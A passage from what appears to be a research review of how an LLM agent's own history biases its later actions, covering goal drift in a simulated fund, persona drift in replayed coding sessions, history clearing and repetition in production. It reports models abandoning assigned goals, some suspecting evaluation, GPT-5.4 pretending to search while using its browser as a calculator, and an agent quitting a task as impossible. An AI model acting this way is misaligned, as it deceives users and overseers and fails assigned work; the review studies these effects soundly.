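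|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.89 |

Each correlation rests on five points, one for each of the five lengths tested, from 2 to 32 steps. With so few points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only GPT-4o's 0.89 clearly does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no correlation. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that most of the correlations are not significant and call the evidence "only suggestive". Even a significant correlation would prove little, because any two things that get worse over a session will be correlated.

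A further check supports the view that the history matters. At the end of the first phase, the researchers emptied the context but kept the instructions and the portfolio, this time without any pressure. Drift no longer grew significantly with the length of the first phase. This rules out a complicated portfolio as the main cause. It doesn't show which part of the history was responsible, because emptying the context removes all of it at once, including the earlier purchases and the length.

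Together, these experiments make it likely that an agent's past actions affect whether it changes course. They do not measure how much of the drift comes from the frequency of an action, because the definition's n and L grew together in the main experiment, and the nonsense experiment changed what the pattern was.

Arike and colleagues also swapped histories between the most faithful model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the least faithful, GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a first phase written by Sonnet. Sonnet bought some of the wrong stocks when it continued one written by GPT-4o mini, which it never did after its own. Most of the individual differences were not statistically significant.

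### Inheriting another agent's mistakes

Giving a model a history written by another model or run, and then observing how it continues, is called context conditioning. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, applied it to newer models in the same simulated fund, with experiments that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. They used a different score:

D = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

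A is the money in stocks that suit the goal, M the money in stocks that don't, and T the total. A fund with 80% in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. The score describes the fund at a given moment, so an agent that has drifted can bring its score back to zero by selling the wrong stocks.

They first repeated the test with emails and articles pressing the agent to abandon its goal of profit. Over 30 steps and ten seeds, every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at zero apart from minor fluctuations. On that test alone, the problem appeared mostly solved in newer models.

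The researchers then took one 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and let each newer model take over for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had previously shown no drift, adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

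They also conditioned the models on goal-switching runs with the goals reversed, so low emissions came first and profit second. GPT-4o-mini completed the first phase and ten steps of the second before the newer model took over. GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently reached a drift score of zero within ten steps after a 16-step first phase, but only GPT-5.1 did so after a 32-step first phase.

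In a third experiment, each model continued its own history. After it had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the original instructions to ask for low emissions, without adding a message to announce the change.

| Model | After GPT-4o-mini's drift under pressure | After GPT-4o-mini's 32-step first phase | New goal after its own 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Recovers consistently | Recovers consistently | Adopts it |
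| GPT-5-mini | Recovers consistently | No consistent recovery | Adopts it |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Identifies the goal, recovers in part | No consistent recovery | Adopts it |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Adopts the drift | No consistent recovery | Adopts it |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Identifies the goal, recovers in part | No consistent recovery | Adopts it |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | No consistent recovery | No consistent recovery | Consistently fails |
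| Qwen3-235B | Adopts the drift | No consistent recovery | Consistently fails |

Reasoning helps here, but less reliably than in the running sums. Claude Sonnet 4.5 adapted to changed instructions only when it used reasoning. In one run, the reasoning version identified its holdings as the opposite of what its instructions required and planned to sell them all. Reasoning did not help the same model recover after GPT-4o-mini's 32-step first phase. A model can recompute a running sum from the list of words, but to correct a portfolio it also has to reverse earlier trades.

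Most of the remaining drift after the 32-step phase came from models that put each new quarter's money into profitable stocks, as instructed, but kept the low-emission stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought. In one ordinary goal-switching run, Qwen3-235B identified two of its holdings as poor performers and candidates for sale, then kept them because nobody had told it to sell. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, but it is hard to call it copying because the new purchases broke with the pattern.

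Unclear instructions may cause part of the drift. The researchers compared the earlier study's prompt with one that explicitly required the agent to use all its money, including money already invested. After inheriting GPT-4o-mini's drift, GPT-5-mini recovered incompletely with the earlier prompt but consistently with the clearer one. With the clearer prompt, most other models drifted as much as before or slightly less, and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted marginally more. GPT-5-mini's good result in the table therefore depends on one sentence added to the prompt.

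A general habit of obeying the developer's instructions does not explain which models resist being led by an inherited history, either. When a user message directly contradicted the original instructions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the original instructions in every run. Qwen3-235B followed them next most often, even though it was among the models most easily led by an inherited history. The Gemini models usually followed the user, but they switched goals without difficulty when the researchers rewrote the instructions.

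A product that hands a session from a cheaper model to a stronger one would create conditions like those in the takeover experiments. The results suggest that the stronger model may not correct the cheaper one's mistakes. They don't establish that it fails because it copies the frequent action, since the inherited history differs from the model's own in several ways. The inherited history contains more of the wrong purchases, and it also comes with a portfolio full of the wrong stocks. In this simulation, an agent that drifts also receives messages praising its new direction, so a model that takes over may infer that the fund's management approves. A better comparison would use a history of equal length in which GPT-4o-mini had kept to its goal.

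The goal-reversal test avoids some of these problems because the model wrote the history itself and its actions were correct at the time. Qwen3-235B's failure on this test is the study's clearest sign of a model continuing its past behaviour against a plain instruction. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether such models overlooked the new instruction or deliberately preferred the old goal.

The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while reports of deaths and threats of bad publicity pressed it to go by medical need instead. Menon and colleagues scored each queue by the share of possible wrong orderings it contained. For example, a queue with two insured patients and one uninsured patient scores 0.5 if the uninsured patient is ahead of one of the insured patients. When given a history in which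 GPT-4o-mini had drifted under pressure, every newer model except Qwen3-235B recovered well. Sorting a queue is simpler than running a fund, and the agent can replace the old order immediately.

The emergency room task also shows that "drift" can be an awkward measure. An agent that puts a dying patient first has departed from its instructions, but the cause may be values it acquired in training rather than anything frequent in its context. Some models in the study also wrote that they might be under evaluation, which could make them behave differently than they would in real use.

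### Imitating one's own responses

To look for signs of conversational inertia inside the model, Wan and colleagues measured how strongly each token of a new response attended to the tokens at about the same position in the model's earlier responses. For the CV agent, the tenth token of the twentieth review would attend strongly to the tokens around the tenth in each of the previous nineteen. They call this diagonal attention because it appears as diagonal lines in a plot of which tokens attend to which. Diagonal attention concerns the alignment of whole responses, unlike contextual entrainment, which a single token can set off.

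As the history grew, attention to the agent's earlier responses rose steadily, while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same. Wan and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent increasingly imitates itself and that length alone does not explain its declining performance.

The same pattern could be harmless, because responses in a fixed format naturally line up and a model may attend to the corresponding position just to keep the format. Wan and colleagues state that they do not claim to have shown that diagonal attention worsens performance. A stronger test would be to suppress that attention and see whether the agent stops repeating itself, much as Niu and colleagues switched off attention heads to reduce entrainment.

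Their maze experiment gives more direct evidence about behaviour. An agent had to find its way to a goal, and the researchers gave it one of two histories of four moves, both ending at the same position. In one, it had moved efficiently (left, left, up, up). In the other, it had gone back and forth (right, left, right, left). They ran 64 episodes of up to 60 further steps. The agent did much worse after the back-and-forth history, although the remaining task was identical.

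This is close to the comparison that B requires, since the histories differ in content but are roughly the same length. However, the efficient history may also be more useful, because it covers more of the maze and so reveals more of its walls. A fairer comparison would use two histories that contain the same information and differ only in how often the agent repeated itself.

The experiment also shows that a pattern can continue after the examples that started it are gone. In one version, the harness kept only the last six rounds, each made up of one observation and the agent's response. The four planted moves soon disappeared from the context, but the agent still scored only 3.1 out of 100. By then it had presumably written new examples of the same back-and-forth movement. When the harness instead occasionally cut the history back to a single round, the score rose to 32.8.

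### Clearing the history

If an agent's history causes the problem, a harness can remove that history. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced self-conditioning in models without reasoning, whereas telling the models to check their own answers did not fully solve it. In the simulated fund, emptying the context had a similar effect. Removing history is easy in tasks where the agent needs little of it. For other work, some developers advise the opposite and leave errors in the context so that the agent can avoid repeating them.

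Wan and colleagues tested the remedy more widely, in eight environments that included a maze, household chores, online shopping, crafting items in a game, and word and sliding-block puzzles. Their method, clipping, lets the history grow to 12 rounds, cuts it back to the latest round, and repeats. They compared it with keeping the whole history (up to a limit in the longer tasks), keeping the last six rounds, and compaction, in which a model replaces older rounds with a summary. The scores below are averages over all eight environments, out of 100.

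| Model | Whole history | Last six rounds | Periodic clearing | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

Qwen3-8B scored higher with periodic clearing than with the whole history in every environment. The largest gain was in the maze, where its score rose from 39 to 83. GPT-4o-mini's average rose by 6.5 points, but the maze and the crafting game account for 6.1 of them. It did better with the whole history at household chores (62.0 against 54.5) and online shopping (45.5 against 39.8).

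The comparison with the whole history doesn't isolate inertia, because clearing also shortens the context, which may help a small model for other reasons. The comparison with the last six rounds is more informative. A history that cycles between 1 and 12 rounds is about as long on average as one that always holds six, yet Qwen3-8B scored 4 points higher with it, so average length cannot explain the difference. The occasional near-empty context may give the agent a chance to break out of a loop, as Wan and colleagues interpret it. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 0.6 points from the same change. It had repeated its last action in 6% of steps in the crafting game, compared with 28% for Qwen3-8B, so there may have been less inertia to remove.

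Clearing the history does harm when the agent still needs the information that was removed. Wan and colleagues ran 50 household tasks 16 times each. In ten of the tasks, the success rates of periodic clearing and the six-round history differed by at least 30 percentage points, and periodic clearing did better in nine of those ten. They attribute such gains to the longer stretches of history that periodic clearing allows, because an agent searching a house must remember which places it has already checked. However, one agent using periodic clearing decided that its task was impossible and kept issuing the command "exit" until the harness cleared the history.

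Summaries can preserve facts without preserving a long run of similar responses. For Qwen3-8B, they scored about as well as periodic clearing, which suggests to Wan and colleagues that much of their benefit comes from shortening the history rather than from what the summary contains. Summaries can also introduce errors. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web-research questions, the researchers tested a version that kept only summaries and the current observation. The agent answered before reaching its step limit in 63.7% of cases, compared with 29.3% when the harness cleared the history without summarising it. With summaries, 37.4% of these early answers were correct, compared with 56.0% without them. The summaries often stated guesses as facts, and the agent may have treated them as such.

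The CV agent could start each review with an empty context and lose almost nothing, provided that its instructions include the criteria. An agent repairing a large program can't clear its context as easily, because its earlier steps contain both the habit it should drop and the results it needs.

### Training a model to resist

Clearing the history does not change the model itself, so Wan and colleagues also tried to weaken the tendency with a training method that needs no human examples or scores from the environment. At the same point in a task, they had the model propose one action after reading the whole history and another after reading only the recent part. They assumed that the action from the long history was more likely to reflect inertia. If the two actions differed, they trained the model to favor the action from the short history over the other. The training used about 1,000 pairs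 from each of the eight environments and changed 0.4% of the model's parameters.

Diagonal attention in Qwen3-8B fell by about 11%, more than attention to earlier responses in general, so the training did not simply teach the model to ignore them. With periodic clearing, the model's average score rose from 68.9 to 72.5. Its results on two general tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

The benefit was much smaller for Llama-3.1-8B. Its score rose from 59.2 to 59.8 with periodic clearing and fell slightly with the whole history. The researchers tested both models in the same environments they had trained them on, so the gain may partly reflect familiarity with those tasks.

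Clearing the history raised Qwen3-8B's score more than training did. With its whole history, the model scored 54.4 before training and 59.0 after. The untrained model scored 68.9 when the harness periodically cleared its history.

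## Tests that replay recorded work sessions

A replay test uses the history from a real work session, and the experimenter controls only what comes next. In the simulated fund and the maze, researchers invented both the task and the history.

### Cutting and branching a session

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, used this method on coding agents, which edit a developer's files and run commands. They collected 57 sessions from 29 people who had worked on their own projects with Claude Code or Codex CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Each measurement takes five steps:

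1. Cut the recorded session at a chosen point and keep the history before it.
2. Give that history to a model and add a probe, such as a question about its favourite programming language.
3. Record the answer and discard the branch. Otherwise the probe would become part of the history for the next measurement.
4. Ask the same question after filler text of the same length and structure.
5. Score both answers and subtract one score from the other.

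The method comes closer to production than a simulation does because the history is real. The rest is still an experiment, since the user never asked the question and isn't there to react, and no work depends on the answer. The researchers also sent the histories to models through public APIs, so the original harness no longer controlled what the model saw.

### Drift in how a model presents itself

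Ding and colleagues were looking for persona drift, a change in the way a model presents itself. In a fresh chat, a model may say that it has no favourite programming language. After hours of coding, it may simply name Python. An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 (a personal claim with no hedging) to 3 (the usual disclaimer of an AI assistant). The drift gap is

Δ = average score after the filler − average score after the real session

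For the main comparison, the researchers took one Claude Code session of 9,643 steps (messages from the user or the agent). They cut it at 12 places and asked 23 models from ten organisations five coding questions. Seventeen models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session, although the researchers tested one of them, Kimi K2.6, at only one place. The table shows a selection of the results.

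| Model | Score after filler | Score after real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

A model that already talks freely about its preferences has little room to drift, because the gap can't be larger than the score after the filler. This may be why Opus 4.1 shows no gap, though Llama 3.3 70B didn't drift either, despite having plenty of room to.

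Claude wrote the session, so for most of these models the test is a case of context conditioning. No one has tested how the 23 models drift over their own sessions.

It is also debatable whether naming a favourite language is an error. The judge marked one answer down to 1 for saying that Python was the pragmatic choice given the work in progress, which is a sensible reading of the question in the middle of a Python project. An answer shows pattern-recognition bias only if the task requires a different answer, and a developer's wish that its model disclaim preferences is a weak form of that requirement.

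### Checks on the judge

A judge that marked down anything written after a coding session would produce a gap on every question. To rule this out, Ding and colleagues asked 22 models plain factual questions, such as the capital of France, and found no gap for 21 of them. The exception, DeepSeek V3, had returned some empty answers.

GPT-5 then rescored 190 of the original answers. It gave the same score as Sonnet 4.6 on 61% of them and came within one point on 94%. Both judges found an average gap of 0.32. For Haiku 4.5, they initially disagreed about the direction of the gap, but that comparison used five questions per condition. With 25 versions of each question, the gaps were 0.90 and 0.82.

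The judges no longer agreed when the researchers tested all 57 sessions instead of one, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the main model. The average gap was 0.165 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, but it ranged from −0.116 to 0.166 across five judges, so whether Sonnet 5 appears to drift at all depends on the judge. Combining the Sonnet and GPT judges gave 0.025, which is indistinguishable from zero. The judges agreed better about which models drift more, and all five scored Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 as drifting more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

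Newer models are not always steadier. In September 2026, the researchers measured a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, the largest in the study, and 0.01 for GPT-6, with Sonnet 4.6 as the only judge of those answers.

The probe's wording might also have caused some of the effect, because each question began with an instruction to set the coding task aside. Without this instruction, Sonnet 4.5 still had a gap of 1.18 late in the session.

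### Output format and length

A test of output format measures the bias more directly, because the instruction is explicit and a simple program can check the result. The researchers asked for a one-line command with no introduction or formatting. The four Claude models in this test followed the instruction less often after a real session than after filler. The drop ranged from 17.5 percentage points for Opus 4.1 to 52.9 for Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.1's persona score hardly changed, but its drop in this test suggests that the persona score missed a real effect of the history.

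Answers also became longer. In the main session, the median answer was 2.3 to 7.9 times as long as after filler, depending on the Claude model. Models from other organisations mostly kept to the format, but some also gave much longer answers, in the most extreme cases at least ten times as long.

The effect depended on how much freedom the instruction left the model. When the instruction required a single word or an exact line of code, Sonnet 4.6's answers were no longer than its answers after filler. Sonnet 5 passed all 900 trials of a later test that stated each format requirement three times.

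These failures are consistent with a model continuing in the style of the session, since an agent's messages to a developer often contain explanations and formatting. But the filler differs from the session in many ways besides how often that style occurs, so the drift gap is not B, which compares histories that differ in the number of matching examples.

### Tool calls on continued tasks

History had the opposite effect on tool use. Ding and colleagues cut the main session at 25 points where the agent was about to call a tool, and scored how closely a model's next call matched the recorded one. The real history raised the score by 0.147 for Sonnet 4.6, 0.189 for Mistral Small and 0.216 for Kimi K2.6, compared with an equally long excerpt from a GPT session on an unrelated task.

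These figures leave out every case where either version failed to produce a usable call. If these failures count as zero, the gains shrink to between 0.070 and 0.139, and only Kimi's gain remains statistically significant.

For Sonnet 4.6, the gain was 0.324 when the next step belonged to the same task as the recent history and 0.024 when it belonged to a different one. The researchers attribute the gain to useful details in the history, such as file paths and error messages, rather than to drift. That seems right, and an operator could lose those details by clearing the history.

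The score can't detect harmful repetition, however, because the call marked correct is whatever the recorded agent did. If that agent was repeating a mistake, a model that repeated it would also score well.

### Does drift build up with repetition?

Sonnet 5's drift was already present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way into each session, and was slightly lower in the last third of a session than in the first. If the influence of repeated patterns built up slowly, drift would instead start near zero, grow through the session and fall when compaction removed the old messages.

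Most of these measurements, however, gave the model a fixed amount of recent history. The number of repetitions it saw may therefore have hardly grown as a session went on, in which case little change in drift would be unsurprising. The researchers repeated the test with complete histories, and drift changed by 0.01 points from start to end (95% interval: −0.17 to 0.18). This rules out a large build-up, but not one about as big as Sonnet 5's average gap.

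Closer measurements near the start of the main session show how early drift can appear:

| Steps in the history | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

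Sonnet 4.5 drifted after a single message, when there were no earlier turns to repeat. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 took between 5 and 25 steps to drift. In those two models, the influence of earlier turns may still have built up quickly, as it did in the experiments on repeated sentences, where the first few copies had the largest effect. An influence that reaches full strength within 25 steps would look flat in measurements taken hundreds of steps apart. The smaller changes further down the table are hard to interpret because most of the values are uncertain by about ±0.4 points.

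Ding and colleagues also replaced the history with a shuffled version of real sessions or with a session on unrelated work. Each replacement shifted Sonnet 5 about as much as the true history did, differing by less than 0.02 points. They conclude that real agentic work in general causes the drift. This is convincing as far as it goes, but the results are little help in judging whether the frequency of phrases matters. Shuffling a history leaves every phrase in it as frequent as before, and an unrelated coding session probably contains much the same style of message. A test of frequency would have to remove some of the repetitions and keep the rest.

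The gap between a real session and a fresh chat with no history was 0.684, but it fell to 0.200 when the real session was compared with meaningless placeholder text. About 70% of the difference between a fresh chat and a real session therefore appears even when the added text has no content. Comparing only fresh chats with long sessions would greatly overestimate the effect of what the sessions contain.

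Compaction made little difference to drift. Over 169 compactions, drift changed by an average of −0.03, within the 0.08 margin the researchers had set in advance for "no meaningful change". If drift depended on thousands of accumulated messages, replacing them with a summary should have reduced it more. The measurements could still have missed a brief reset, because in the main session they came about 100 steps after each compaction, and both Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 had initially drifted within 25 steps.

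These results suggest that real working context has an effect that starts early in a session rather than building slowly throughout it. They don't show how much a few early repetitions contribute to that effect.

### A remedy in one short exchange

Ding and colleagues largely reversed the drift by inserting about 78 tokens just before the question. The inserted text was a reminder that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, followed by an example of a request answered with a bare command. Scores rose close to 3 for nearly all models. In Sonnet 4.5, the effect showed no sign of fading after 20 further exchanges.

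The reminder more or less gives the model the answer that the judge rewards, so a high score afterwards is expected. It also raised Opus 4.1 to 2.77, far above the model's 0.88 after plain filler. The exchange therefore gives the model a new instruction rather than restoring its behavior from before the session.

The researchers tried placebo exchanges of the same shape to separate the effect of the reminder's content from that of the interruption. One placebo asked for bare unit conversions and showed "2000" as the answer to a question about two kilometres in metres. On the persona questions, Sonnet 5 scored 1.54 with no exchange, between 1.90 and 2.16 with the placebos, and 2.91 with the real reminder, so part of the improvement comes from any short, orderly exchange. Stating the instruction twice, once before the history and once after it, worked slightly better than the reminder, at 2.99.

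The reminder's content made no detectable difference for output formats. On four demanding formats unrelated to commands, Sonnet 5 passed 82.1% of trials with no exchange, 90.2% with the remedy and 89.4% with the unit-conversion placebo. Nearly all the failures were correct answers wrapped in code formatting. The placebo contains a recent example of an answer without code formatting, which the model may have imitated. If so, one recent example partly offset a long history, which would be hard to explain by frequency alone. But this experiment had no filler condition, so it does not show that the history caused the failures.

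### OpenAI's replays of ChatGPT conversations

Donated sessions can't show how often a behaviour occurs in production, because the donors are not a random sample of users. A company can draw a random sample from its own traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers cut off each conversation after a randomly chosen user message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used the results to forecast how often the model would misbehave. After its release, they checked the forecasts against real traffic.

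In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half. The method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, compared with 7 for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. Some forecasts were far off. The researchers expected GPT-5.4 to use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but it did so in 35.2.

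They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. To measure the effect of the conversations themselves, they had GPT-5.4 continue conversations conducted by GPT-5.2 and then ones conducted by GPT-5.4. Switching between the two changed the estimated rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most, so it mattered fairly little for the behaviours they tracked which model had written the earlier replies. This effect is milder than the inherited goal drift in the simulated fund, but the model there inherited a portfolio full of the wrong stocks, and most chats give a model less to inherit.

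Replayed conversations also avoid a weakness of simulations, which models sometimes suspect are tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell evaluations from ordinary use, it labelled 5.1% of the replays and 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations. For every set of conventional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%.

Agents are harder to replay because the files and services their tools act on have since changed. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using a second model to simulate the tools' responses. That model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time and past tool results. When another model was asked to tell the real continuation from the simulated one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

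The 20 behaviours in the ChatGPT forecasts don't include repetition or pattern-following. Adding such a behaviour would give a rate of repetition but not a rate of bias, because each conversation would have only one version of its history. Outsiders would also struggle to run this test because laboratories usually can't share private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges in a companion post.

### Replays that change the history

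Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compares models that see a whole conversation with models that see only the user's side. The study also used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check 150 conversations for "context pollution", in which a model relies too heavily on its own past replies, and found it in roughly 14% of turns. In one example, a model reused settings for one method of data analysis in code for a different method.

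That is close to pattern-recognition bias in real conversations, but the 14% comes from another model's reading of the transcripts, not from a comparison of two branches. Leaving out the replies isn't a clean test of frequency either, because it shortens the context and, as *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) points out, removes drafts and decisions that the user may refer to later. To fix this, the paper rebuilds the task description from the user's messages. On WildChat, GPT-5-mini preferred the resulting replies to those produced from either the full or the shortened history, but the preference depends on the judge.

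Other replay methods vary something else. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores an agent to an earlier step in a test environment, swaps one action and lets the agent continue. As a placebo, it also repeats this with the original action, to measure how often a second attempt succeeds by luck. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes replaying production investigations with the same history and recorded tool results, but with a different model or different instructions.

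A replay can differ from the original session if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. Copies of the same saved state agreed with one another but behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% did. The saved files left out the position of the random-number generator, and once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original run. A replay of the CV agent could go wrong in the same way, and comparing the copies only with each other would not reveal the error.

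Pakhomov and Nijkamp sort the ways researchers have changed an agent's history into four kinds: repairing its errors, attributing a message to a different source, substituting neutral or idealised text of equal length, and inserting an error or a summary. None of the four varies repetitiveness itself. The nearest case they cite comes from simulated games. Other researchers replaced most of an 80-round history with invented records of cooperation, and one model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%. None of the replays of real sessions described here made a history more or less repetitive while keeping its length the same.

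## Logs and measurements from deployed systems

Unlike replays, logs record what a system did in actual use. The closest thing to a measured case of pattern-following in production comes from a company whose model explains the program code behind bank transactions.

### Runaway repetition in a financial system

In *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, Wang, Zou and Min of Shenzhen Sunline Tech describe a system that turns source code into written business rules and flowcharts. It works through transactions in batches of 20, one after another. Each transaction uses several blocks of code called service methods. For each method, the model traces which other methods it calls, writes out its rules and converts them into flowchart code. One last call to the model produces a flowchart of the whole transaction. If tracing method i takes Dᵢ calls, a transaction needs

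1 + Σ (Dᵢ + 2) calls

A transaction with ten methods and three tracing calls for each would therefore need 51.

A call normally takes 2 to 14 seconds. In some calls, however, the model started to repeat itself and kept writing until it reached the maximum output length. The repetition took three forms:

- Business rules: the model wrote valid rules for lifting restrictions on an account, then began to cycle. Rules 17 to 22 had the same content as rules 11 to 16, and rule 23 started the cycle again.
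- Method calls: the correct list had six entries. The model wrote the name of one general-purpose method over and over, with an occasional correct entry in between.
- Flowcharts: in the flowchart language PlantUML, each "if" needs a closing "endif". The model kept writing "endif" until it ran out of space.

The repeated method calls come close to pattern-recognition bias, because the researchers' published prompt for this task tells the model to list each call only once. However, the model may have been copying a pattern from its input as well as from its own output, since the source code may also have used that method many times.

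The researchers tested two versions of their fine-tuned model, one with its extra trained weights kept separate and one with them merged into the model. Runaway repetition affected 8 of 10 batch runs with the first version and 3 of 4 with the second, which gives the reported range of 75% to 80%. A normal run took 28 minutes. Affected runs took 100 to 160 minutes with the first version and 40 to 70 with the second.

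Fourteen runs are too few for a precise rate: the 95% interval for the combined 11 of 14 is about 52% to 92%. The rate per batch is also much higher than the rate per output, because a batch contains many calls and presumably counts as affected if any one of them runs away. If a batch had 300 calls (an invented figure) and each had an independent 0.5% chance of running away, 78% of batches would be affected.

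The paper is inconsistent about what took 28 minutes. Its workflow description gives this as the time for one transaction, but its comparison of runs gives it as the time for a batch of 20. The figure probably refers to the whole batch, because at 28 minutes per transaction a normal batch would take more than nine hours, while affected batches finished in 40 to 160 minutes.

### What stopped the repetition

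The system originally used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Beam search keeps several candidate texts, five in this case, and ranks them by the combined probability of their tokens. Early stopping, when turned on, ends the search as soon as five candidates are complete.

| Decoding method | Batch runs | Runs with runaway repetition | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
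| Greedy | 22 | 77.3% | 91.9 minutes |
| Beam search, early stopping off | 10 | 60% | 73.5 minutes |
| Beam search, early stopping on | 20 | 0% | 27.8 minutes |

Early stopping made a clear difference. Beam search without it may not have helped at all, because the difference between 17 of 22 runs and 6 of 10 could be due to chance. The 0% failure rate is also uncertain, since a system that failed in 14% of runs would still produce 20 clean runs in a row about one time in 20.

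Wang, Zou and Min describe beam search as a treatment for the symptom, and they tried two other remedies. A presence penalty stopped the repetition of business rules, which had occurred in 4 of 30 cases in one test and 9 of 30 in another, but it did not work for the method calls or the flowcharts. The researchers also trained the model to prefer correct outputs over versions with 2, 4, 8 or 16 repeats, which nearly eliminated all three forms of repetition. However, the reported drop in method-call repetition from 60% to 2% can't be right as stated, because the test had only 25 cases and a single case is 4%.

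To support their explanation that repetition reinforces itself, the researchers add a mathematical model in which a greedy decoder never escapes from a loop, but their example doesn't fit it. In the list of method calls, the language model wrote the same name seven times, added a correct entry, wrote the name three more times, added another correct entry and only then got stuck. The researchers also present a repetition rate of 77.3% as a prediction of the mathematical model, but that is exactly the rate in the 22 greedy runs, which suggests that they fitted the model to those runs.

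It is also unclear why some greedy runs did not have the problem, since greedy decoding should give the same output for the same input. Perhaps the runs used different transactions, or small numerical differences in the software changed which token scored highest.

### One output or many decisions

This case shows that runaway repetition happened in a working system and caused most of the delay, since changing the decoding method removed both. The evidence comes from one firm, which used greedy decoding and an unnamed fine-tuned model. The batches were test runs, so the 77.3% does not measure how often the problem occurred in everyday use.

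The model was repeating text within a single output, so the case does not show an agent copying its past decisions. The CV agent would be doing the same if it wrote "the applicant lacks the certificate" five hundred times in its first review. To study copying between decisions in the financial system, the researchers would need to know whether the model's work on earlier transactions was still in its context, and then vary whether it was. They do not compare early and late transactions in a batch.

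The remedy, early stopping, does not apply to the CV agent either. It helps if the model can finish several candidate answers before it gets stuck in a loop. The CV agent's candidates would all begin from a context with the same nineteen rejections, and a wrong rejection can be short and complete.

### Where the logs of coding sessions come from

Coding agents work through many separate actions, so their logs are a better place to look for copied decisions. Several recent studies use logs that developers made public:

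- Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, collected 11,579 sessions from 899 developers. These developers used SpecStory, a tool that saves chats with an AI assistant as files in the project, and published the files on GitHub. The researchers kept sessions from code editors and left out those from command-line agents.
- Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects. The developers had opted into Entire.io, a tool that records sessions with coding agents and links them to saved versions of the code.
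- Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, combined 14,789 SpecStory sessions with 5,785 from an earlier release of SWE-chat, for a total of 20,574.
- Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, collected 7,581 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. GitHub's Copilot agent wrote them after a developer assigned it an issue. The researchers took only closed or merged requests, from August 2025 onwards, in projects that at least 100 GitHub users had starred.

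The SpecStory and SWE-chat studies overlap heavily, so they are not three independent confirmations of anything. None of the four samples is random, and none includes private company projects. About 69% of the SWE-chat sessions come from one product, Claude Code. Rates from such a sample can change quickly as more people join. The share of agent-written code that survived into the developers' saved versions was 44% in the early release, with about 6,000 sessions, and 59% in the release with almost 18,000.

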